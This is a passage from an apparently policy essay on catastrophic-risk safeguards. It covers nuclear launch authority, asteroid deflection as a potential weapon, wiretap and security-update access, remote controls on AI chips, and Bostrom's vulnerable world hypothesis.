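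Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing the weapons would remove its risks. Her case against requiring a second person's approval is persuasive for retaliation under attack. Her objections to requiring it for a first strike in peacetime show that such a law would be hard to write and pass, but not that it would make the country less safe.

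Congress has not adopted any of these proposals. Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill in September 2016, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service memorandum, and reintroduced it in January 2025. Peters introduced his in May 2025. Dumbacher thought such bills were unlikely to advance and found that few members had signed on to them, although 61 per cent of Americans in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with sole authority.

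Some reformers would give the president more time instead. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina want land-based missiles taken off high alert, so that a president could not launch them within minutes of a false alarm. Submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. Weaver replies that if two rivals both did this, they might race to return their missiles to high alert in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike.

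Congress has been moving away from this idea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of the House defence bill for 2027 lists a ban on lowering the missiles' alert level but no limit on launch authority. ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill that month in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

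### The Biden–Xi statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment while in government, presents it as a safeguard against handing the decision to AI.

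The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to verify compliance. It also does not specify how much a human has to do. A leader with five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation still formally makes the decision. The statement does not settle the questions about Perimeter, because Russia is not a party to it.

In December 2024, Congress used its annual defence law to make it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee asked for a report on the Pentagon's efforts to engage China on reducing nuclear risks.

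Dumbacher thinks the main danger from AI comes before the launch decision, when a system feeds false information into intelligence or early warning. Keeping a human in charge of the launch would not correct this error. In the minutes before a decision, a president with sole authority might have no independent way to check whether the reported attack was real.

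## Asteroid deflection and its use as a weapon

Some scientists propose using nuclear weapons to push a large asteroid off a collision course with Earth. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone able to do this could also push a harmless asteroid towards Earth. In a related paper with Alan Harris and Greg Canavan, they called this the "deflection dilemma". People will eventually need the technology to prevent a large impact, but somebody could use it to cause one.

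Sagan liked to compare the problem to the fate of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. According to Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance*, its people drained a marsh to improve public health, which removed the barrier that had kept their enemies out. The comparison is loose, because the Camarinans destroyed a defence, whereas Sagan feared that somebody could turn a defence against its owners.

### The odds of impact and of misuse

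In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the odds of such an impact during the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000.

They had no comparable figure for misuse and called its yearly probability "unknown but probably much higher". As evidence, they cited Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive. They doubted that the threat of nuclear retaliation would have stopped a man like him. They also worried about religious fanatics and careless technicians.

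An attacker would need a suitable asteroid. The four scientists calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could divert one, 1991 OA, into Earth's path in 2070. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids up to a kilometre across whose orbits crossed Earth's. Sagan and Ostro expected about one of these a century to pass close enough to be diverted into Earth, but they estimated that there were about 2,000 in total. If astronomers found them all, an attacker would have a candidate roughly every five years at the same rate, so finding asteroids to warn of natural impacts also helps an attacker choose one.

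Sagan and Ostro still wanted the survey. Six telescopes could find more than 95 per cent of the large asteroids within 30 years, for about $300 million. They advised against building anything to deflect an asteroid until astronomers found one that was going to hit Earth. They expected decades of warning and thought later technology would be cheaper and safer.

Natural impacts now look less likely than they did in 1994. NASA currently estimates that an object large enough to threaten civilisation hits Earth once every few million years, according to FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*. If the interval is three million years, the odds are 1 in 30,000 per century. Surveys have also found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of these is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Leaving comets aside, these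 findings reduce the odds for this century to less than 1 in 300,000 without any asteroid being deflected.

### How a small push becomes a large miss

Earth travels the width of its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late can miss it. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes the size of its orbit and therefore the time each lap takes. For a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed by one part in a million lengthens every lap by about three parts in a million, and the delay grows with each lap. After a time *t*, a change in speed of Δ*v* has moved the asteroid along its path by roughly

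3 × Δ*v* × *t*.

Deflecting an asteroid by Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, requires changing its speed by 7 millimetres per second if engineers act ten years before impact, but by only 1.4 millimetres per second if they act fifty years before.

NASA tested such a push on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Mission leaders aimed to shorten Dimorphos's orbit by 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun*. The latest measurement, in *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026), shows that the orbit shortened by 33.24 minutes. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed along its orbit by 2.7 millimetres per second, a figure that *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026)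 uses to work out the asteroid's mass.

Most of that push came from recoil, as rock flew off Dimorphos in the direction the spacecraft had come from. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) cites a total push 3.6 times what the spacecraft's momentum alone would have given. DART also slowed the pair of asteroids in their orbit around the Sun by just over 10 micrometres per second, according to Science News' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun*.

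A lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos, pushed as hard as DART pushed Dimorphos 25 years before an impact, would move by about one Earth radius. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide is ten times as wide and about a thousand times as heavy, so the same spacecraft would move it only about 6 kilometres in that time. DART did not demonstrate a destructive capability far beyond nuclear weapons, although Open Forum's *Planet wars*, an opinion piece written before the test, claimed that a success would. Moving an asteroid that could end civilisation would take about a thousand such spacecraft, some much heavier ones or, as Sagan and Ostro assumed, nuclear explosives.

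### Why aiming is harder than deflecting

An attacker trying to steer an asteroid into Earth needs more precision than a defender, who can make it miss with almost any large enough push. Suppose an asteroid is due to pass 100,000 kilometres from Earth's centre in twenty years. A push of about 5 centimetres per second would make it hit Earth, but it would miss if the push were more than about 6 per cent too strong or too weak. Debris thrown off by a spacecraft's impact adds to the push, and in the DART test it made the total 3.6 times as large as the impact alone would have. If the attacker had planned for no help from debris and got the same increase, the asteroid would pass 260,000 kilometres away on the other side.

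The direction of a push is uncertain too. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* estimates that nearly all the momentum of the tracked boulders pointed south, out of the plane of Dimorphos's orbit, though the momentum figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three. In November 2026, the European spacecraft Hera found that DART had flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that Dimorphos is now tumbling chaotically and that hundreds of boulders are orbiting it and its companion, Didymos. A second push would have to allow for the asteroid's new shape, its tumbling, the boulders around it and the uncertain direction of the push.

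An attacker could correct the errors along the way by using the method Sagan and Ostro recommended for defenders, which is to "herd" the asteroid with a series of smaller explosions and measure its orbit after each one. But this takes more launches and years, which makes the attack harder to keep secret.

Sagan and Ostro recognised that many countries would be watching an asteroid like 1991 OA. They were less sure that anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and thought the asteroid might hide the flashes. Orbit monitoring has improved since then. NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids in December 2025, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*. Astronomers would probably notice a change in the orbit of a large asteroid, but small ones can fade from view for years.

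States also have quicker weapons. In *Space Weapons Earth Wars*, a RAND Corporation study, Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) considered small asteroids that would strike with the force of tens of kilotons to many megatons. They found that an attacker could routinely identify a suitable asteroid within a month or two, but would need months more to bring it down. They concluded that countries with nuclear weapons might have only an academic interest in the idea.

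*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, makes the fullest case against Sagan's fear. It argues that a large asteroid would destroy friends as well as enemies, that it can be used only once, and that a group wanting to kill everybody would find biological weapons much cheaper. It also points out that the intended victims could use similar technology to push the asteroid away.

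These objections weaken the example of Hitler in particular. He gave his order in the last weeks of the war and wanted it carried out at once, whereas a ruler who chose an asteroid would need people to obey him for years, and a successor could undo the work. The objections apply less to accidents. In *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, Boley and Byers (2021) warn about asteroids with many "keyholes", small regions of space where Earth's gravity would bend an asteroid's path so that it returned to hit the planet later. Apophis, which will pass about 38,000 kilometres from Earth's centre in 2029, is one such asteroid. If a spacecraft sent to study it hit it by mistake, the collision could create a future impact emergency. Boley and Byers therefore want some missions to be modified or severely limited, even if that hinders science.

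If an attacker steered an asteroid toward Earth, others could push it back only if they had a deflection system of their own. If one agency held the world's only system and a hostile group captured it, everyone else would have to build another before the asteroid arrived. Because it is easier to make an asteroid miss Earth than hit it, the world might be safer if several countries had this technology than if only one did.

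### Deudney's warning about space colonies

Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) revived Sagan's concern. According to Founders Pledge, Deudney thinks asteroid bombardment is more plausible once people have settled other planets. A colony on Mars could attack Earth without ruining its own climate. It would also be closer to the main asteroid belt, and its companies might routinely move asteroids for mining, so the skills and equipment would already exist.

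Founders Pledge replies that defenders would still have the advantage, and that a society able to throw asteroids between planets would have better weapons, such as energy beams that arrive almost instantly. Even at the speed of one of the fastest known asteroids, a rock would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. The reply is reasonable but, like Deudney's warning, relies on guesses about technology far in the future.

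Some of the numbers in this debate are unreliable. A table that Founders Pledge bases on *Dark Skies* gives 4 million megatons for asteroids 100 to 300 metres wide. That cannot be the energy of a single asteroid, because Sagan and Ostro estimated only 100,000 megatons for an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide.

### Who would decide on a deflection

A deflection can endanger people even when no one intends harm. A slow push moves the predicted point of impact across Earth's surface until the asteroid would miss. If the engine fails halfway, the asteroid may hit a country that was not originally at risk. *Threat Mitigation*, a study of a tugboat-like spacecraft, concludes that the public must have great confidence in the agency that carries out the deflection. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this risk the "Real Deflection Dilemma" and adds that a state able to divert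 an asteroid only partly might choose which region it hits.

Garretson and Kaupa (2008), in *Planetary Defense*, proposed putting one American agency in charge and suggested Strategic Command, which also runs the country's nuclear forces. Open Forum argues instead for a consortium of leading states with sole legal authority over moving asteroids. That would make it harder for one government to misuse the technology, but the consortium would face the Soviet Union's objection from 1946 that a hostile majority might control it. Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* describes a similar choice between the United States acting alone and an international agency coordinating the response, and notes the concern that foreign states could misuse shared technology.

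If several states could steer asteroids, one of them might also mistake a natural impact for an attack. After a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, a Russian politician blamed American weapons tests, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 24*. His claim would have been harder to dismiss if the United States had owned a system for steering asteroids.

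### The 2024 YR4 alert

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a test of how much warning people might get. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 53 and 67 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office two days after the risk passed 1 per cent.

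The estimated risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth rose to 3.1 per cent in February 2025, before further observations ruled out any significant danger. A 4.3 per cent chance of it hitting the Moon remained until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in February 2026. In March, NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) adds that the new orbit rules out a collision with Earth for the next hundred years.

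The warning time was nominally eight years, but some of it might have been unusable. The asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, and before astronomers found a way to observe it with Webb, they did not expect to see it again until 2028. If they had still not ruled out an Earth impact when it faded, governments might have had to choose between building a spacecraft for an asteroid that would probably miss and waiting until about four years remained. DART took more than four years to get from preliminary design to launch.

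Sagan and Ostro predicted that a thorough survey would reveal thousands of near misses, and that public anxiety might lead to demands for defences against threats that did not exist. The 2024 YR4 alert ended without any government building such a defence.

### Building a defence only when needed

Whether to build a deflection system in advance depends mainly on how much warning there would be. Governments face the same choice about whether to build a surveillance system early and keep it on standby, but few threats can be detected as far ahead as an asteroid.

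| Threat | Likely warning | Building after detection | Having a system ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid found by a survey | Decades or longer | Probably in time | Adds little |
| Asteroid like 2024 YR4 | About eight years | Possible if its orbit becomes clear early | Saves several years |
| Small asteroid found late | Two years or less | Too late | Might work |
| Comet from the outer solar system | A few months | Too late | Probably too late |

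A ready-made deflection system reduces the risk only when there is time to use it but not to build it. Sagan and Ostro compared the danger of misuse with the whole risk of a natural impact. This overstated the benefit of a ready-made system, because most large asteroids should give enough warning to build one. Even if a system could stop every large asteroid that astronomers have not yet found, it would be needed less than once in 300,000 centuries at the present rate. It would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of a catastrophic misuse or accident were higher than that. Nobody can show that a stock of nuclear explosives, with rockets ready to carry them to asteroids, would be that safe. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* also argued against keeping nuclear devices on standby, and predicted that the need for them would virtually disappear after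 2020.

The case for waiting is weaker for small asteroids. One the size of a football field hits about every 2,000 years, which is a 5 per cent chance per century, and surveys have missed many of them. A spacecraft like DART would also deflect a small asteroid much faster. If an asteroid 60 metres wide had the same density as Dimorphos and threw off debris similarly, the impact would move it by Earth's radius in less than two years. Keeping a few such spacecraft ready could save a city, and nobody could use them to end civilisation. An attacker might still steer a small asteroid towards a city, but any state capable of that would have faster ways to destroy the city.

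Even a policy of waiting requires some preparation. The size of DART's push surprised its planners, and engineers who had never tried a deflection would have to learn from their mistakes while the asteroid approached. The National Space Society has recommended that NASA test new methods in space and study what asteroids are made of. Better telescopes would give earlier warning without giving anyone a new way to move an asteroid, although they would also find more asteroids that an attacker could use. NASA is developing one such telescope, the Near-Earth Object Surveyor, according to Rivkin and de Wit, who led the Webb observations of 2024 YR4.

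Comets are the hardest case for both approaches. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for up to a quarter of the serious danger, but believed that an adequate defence was beyond the world's means and would bring even less acceptable risks. They accepted this gap in protection and hoped that detectors far from the Sun would eventually give earlier warning.

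## Wiretap systems, security software and remote switches in AI chips

A government can wait until astronomers find a dangerous asteroid before it builds a way to deflect it, but some other defences need access to be set up in advance. Many countries make telephone companies build wiretap access into their networks, because police who need to tap a phone cannot wait for engineers to redesign the network. Makers of security software need standing access to customers' computers so that they can change them quickly when a new threat appears. Some governments and researchers want similar access to AI chips, to find smuggled ones or stop dangerous uses.

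The equipment can check a command's form but not its purpose, like a missile crew with a launch order. Anyone who gains control of the access can therefore use it as its owner would. Intruders have turned wiretap systems against the governments that relied on them, and in 2024 a security company disabled millions of computers by mistake. These incidents were serious but did not come close to threatening civilisation. The same kinds of failure could do far more damage if one point of access controlled more of what people depend on.

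### The Athens affair

Around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics, intruders began tapping mobile phones through Vodafone Greece's network. *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (Blaze, 2007) puts the number of phones at over a hundred, most of them belonging to politicians. *The Athens Affair* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) lists the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officers, activists and journalists among the victims.

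The equipment came from the Swedish company Ericsson, which had already installed part of a system for lawful wiretaps. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate it. Vodafone had not paid. The intruders planted their own software in four telephone exchanges and used the dormant function. Spinellis, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, confirms that they used the exchanges' lawful interception capability.

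Vodafone had the software that could tap calls, but it had not bought the system that manages authorised taps and keeps a record of them, which would have helped it notice misuse. An intruder may be able to switch on a control that a government has left off, so leaving it off may not postpone the risk.

Vodafone found the software in March 2005, after it asked Ericsson to investigate problems delivering text messages. Its chief executive ordered the software removed and later said the company had to react immediately. This ended the tapping but also warned the intruders. According to The Register (2007), Vodafone erased crucial logs and destroyed the visitors' book at one exchange, which hampered later investigations. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

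Nobody had identified the culprit when Blaze wrote in 2007. The Register pointed out that a Greek firm did much of Ericsson's software development for these exchanges, so people in Athens had the rare skills the intrusion required. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had worked at the American embassy, but no court is known to have convicted anyone. The intruders may have been insiders, an ally's intelligence service, or both.

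### Salt Typhoon and the American wiretap systems

A 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In the autumn of 2024, newspapers reported that hackers working for China had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems that handle such orders. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon.

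The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The White House later counted nine American companies among the victims. It thought the hackers had targeted the calls and texts of probably fewer than 100 people, but had taken the call records of many more.

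Copied wiretap information could be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it might reveal which of the service's agents the FBI was watching. Those agents could then stop work or feed investigators false information. A network with no central record of its wiretaps would be harder to exploit this way, but also harder to audit, as Vodafone discovered.

The joint statement does not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls, and large telephone networks have many other weaknesses. The Salt Typhoon case is therefore good evidence that intruders will take wiretap records when they can reach them, but weaker evidence than the Athens affair that a wiretap function makes a network easier to tap.

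Attribution is firmer here than in the Athens case. In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Sichuan company that it said was directly involved. In August, agencies from thirteen countries linked the wider campaign to three Chinese companies that supplied China's intelligence services, and the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. China denies responsibility.

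In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The FBI had complained for years that such encryption hindered its investigations. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also obliged companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, after a change of administration.

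### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed.

CrowdStrike's software checks for signs of an intrusion, and the update described new ones. The software was designed to handle 20 pieces of information, but the update made it try to read a twenty-first that was not there. An ordinary program would have closed with an error, but CrowdStrike's ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault crashes the whole computer. Security companies put their software there so that it can start early and is hard for an intruder to switch off.

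The update reached so many machines because CrowdStrike sent this type of file to everyone at once. Cautious customers had chosen to run older versions of the software, but that setting did not cover these files. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing at every start before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Disk encryption slowed the work, because staff first had to find each computer's recovery key.

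The 8.5 million computers were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which buy the strongest protection. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix used a model to estimate that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out small firms and other countries. About 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again within a week.

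CrowdStrike has since added tests, begun sending such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the machines and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft began work on letting security software run outside the kernel.

Staging leaves the other 99 per cent waiting for protection. An hour's delay hardly matters against a slow attack, but some malicious programs have spread around the world within hours. Protecting everybody more quickly also means that a company's own mistakes can reach them sooner.

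### The argument over built-in access

The case for built-in access is strongest when police already have a warrant. American judges authorise roughly two thousand wiretaps a year in criminal cases, but a suspect can make one useless by using strong encryption. Police argue that a court's permission should be enough to read a message, as it is to search a house. If an attack could kill thousands, being unable to read the plotters' messages would be a serious problem.

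Fifteen computer security specialists, including Blaze and Schneier, answered this argument in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They objected that nobody knew how to build such access for the police without weakening security for everyone else, though they did not dispute that police would benefit.

Modern encrypted services often use a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so somebody who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. The specialists objected that police access would require someone to keep those keys, or a way to recover them. They also objected to the added complexity, because each new feature can interact with the others in ways its designers did not foresee. They warned too that whoever held the keys would become a concentrated target, and used the Athens affair as an example.

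They also asked which governments would get access. A company that can decrypt messages for the FBI can do it for China or Russia, and might have to if it wants to do business there. A safeguard against hackers would not solve this problem, because each government would be making a lawful demand.

An earlier attempt to guarantee wiretap access, the Clipper chip, had failed partly for technical reasons. The American government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping copies of the keys itself. The next year Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but block the government's access. Criminals could therefore have avoided the wiretaps, while honest users would still have risked having their stored keys stolen.

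Some built-in access already exists. Companies that send automatic updates to phones and computers could use them to spy on customers or disable their machines, and most people accept this risk because unpatched software is more dangerous. The CrowdStrike outage shows how much power these companies already have. Defenders of built-in access can cite this precedent, and it gives some support to adding more access, but it gives at least as much support to protecting the existing access more carefully.

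### Location, usage and remote disabling

AI chips are an attractive place for controls because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical and easy to count, and come from a very concentrated supply chain. An appendix compares computing power with uranium, which the planners of 1946 hoped to control at its source. Unlike a uranium mine, a chip could be monitored or controlled remotely for as long as it runs.

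| Control | What its holder can do | Danger if someone captures it | Danger if it malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Learn roughly where a chip is | Reveals where customers keep their chips | Makes a lawful customer look like a smuggler |
| Usage reporting | Learn how much computing a customer does, or what kind | Reveals commercial or military secrets | Prompts action against harmless work, or misses dangerous work |
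| Remote disabling | Slow chips down or stop them | Lets an attacker stop many data centres | Stops many data centres by accident |

Location verification can work by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a digital signature that no other device should be able to produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sent its message, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the chip's secret key.

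A location check can distinguish Singapore from Beijing but not one building from another, so it need not reveal much. Usage reporting reveals more. *Computing Power* discusses requiring cloud companies to report large-scale training, and using privacy-protecting methods to monitor what chips are doing. Some of these methods still need basic research.

Remote disabling has the largest potential benefit. If a group were training an AI system that could help it kill millions of people, a location record would show only where to send the police. A remote switch might stop the training at once, even in a country whose government refused to act. But because so few companies design AI chips, one switch could also disable most of the world's supply. *Computing Power* warns that central stores of information can be tempting targets, and that such controls could also create new security risks. Its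 contributors disagree about which of the controls, if any, would be desirable.

The three types of control can also merge. Software that a customer installs to prove where its chips are may already measure how heavily they are used, and its supplier could add a shutdown command in a later update. Enforcing a law that permits only location checks therefore requires someone to inspect the updates.

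### The H20 dispute

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, made the less powerful H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China. In July 2025, after the United States allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The agency claimed, without publishing technical evidence, that American experts had revealed ways to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely.

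In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied the claim and argued against ever adding such controls, which he called single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He wrote that being able to erase a stolen phone is different because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

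Reber's argument is close to that of *Keys Under Doormats*, though Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers and discourage new American rules. His long list of equipment that uses Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar, makes a universal kill switch sound frightening, but most American proposals concern only powerful chips for data centres.

He could not settle the dispute either. Outsiders cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of components has no hidden function, and China had its own reasons to doubt an American product, including a wish to promote Chinese ones. Suspicion of a remote switch can therefore do some of the same harm as a real one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also questions whether openly declared controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

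Nvidia has since moved closer to the controls it opposed. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. It covers more than 100,000 chips and verifies their identity and location for American government audits.

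Customers know about this, and it is not a kill switch. But Reber had defended monitoring software by arguing that customers consented to it, and a company that can't buy chips without the software has little choice.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, two months before the H20 dispute, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025). As first written, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported AI chips. Exporters would have had to report credible signs of smuggling or tampering. The department would also have studied ways to check what chips were being used for and to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, and could then have made such methods compulsory. China's suspicion of remote shutdowns therefore had some basis in proposed US legislation, though not in any evidence about the H20.

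The main argument for the bill is that existing enforcement has failed. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites $2.5 billion in smuggled chip sales. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the government must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which allow smuggling. It says location checks would let American companies sell more chips abroad with less risk.

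In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to defend the claim that tracking is impossible.

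A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered for the House defence bill in June, is much milder than Cotton's. The Commerce Department would first consult industry and the public, and have a year to impose requirements. Exporters might be able to meet them with inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States, and the department could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

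The June version also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), but this wording does not forbid either. The department would still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use and could later require improved controls, although it would have to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

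It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The record would help investigators find smugglers, but an intruder would also learn from it where other countries keep much of their AI computing. A timing check needs much less information, since it only has to show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server. The record may therefore be a greater security risk than the check.

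By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's annual defence bill already included it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed that package.

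Infobae notes that the act would reveal where a diverted chip was but would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

### Limits on what a remote command could do

*Computing Power* suggests that governments limit such controls by leaving small-scale computing alone, using methods that protect privacy, and controlling chips in advance only where punishing misuse afterwards would be too late. Governments would also periodically review which chips still needed controls. The paper also proposes requiring several parties to agree before a very large training run could go ahead. This form of threshold authorisation would make it harder for one captured official to approve a dangerous project.

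Engineers could also limit the damage from a single wrong command. A command might slow a chip down or stop it exchanging data with thousands of others, which would interrupt the training of a large model but let smaller tasks continue. Engineers could also copy CrowdStrike's remedy and send commands in stages. If no command could reach more than 1 per cent of chips in a day, an attacker would need 100 days to stop them all, and the owners would probably notice long before then. But the same limit would mean that a government needed 50 days to stop a dangerous system running on half the world's chips.

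If an attack, a fault or a war shut down the office that issues Foster's licences, the chips would stop as their licences expired, whereas chips with a kill switch would keep running if the office that controls the switch shut down. If each licence lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly, a week's shutdown would stop about 23 per cent of the chips, or all of them if licences lasted only a day.

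Long licences therefore protect people against the licensing office, but they also give smugglers and dangerous projects more time. A 30-day licence could still interrupt the training of a large AI model, which often takes months, but it would do little against a group that already had a trained model and needed the chips for only an hour.

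## Worldwide surveillance and world government

Controls on AI chips can work because the chips are scarce and few companies can make them. Such controls would be useless against a weapon that anyone could build from household materials. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that a civilisation might have to watch everyone in the world to survive such a weapon, and that containing some other inventions would take an authority above national governments.

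### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and they cannot uninvent a technology once they have drawn it.

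Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

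In this version of history, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea. A government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed researchers would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Confiscating the materials would fail too, because glass and metal are everywhere. After losing several cities, governments might execute people on the spot for possessing the materials and pay informants to report their neighbours. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

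The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
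- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

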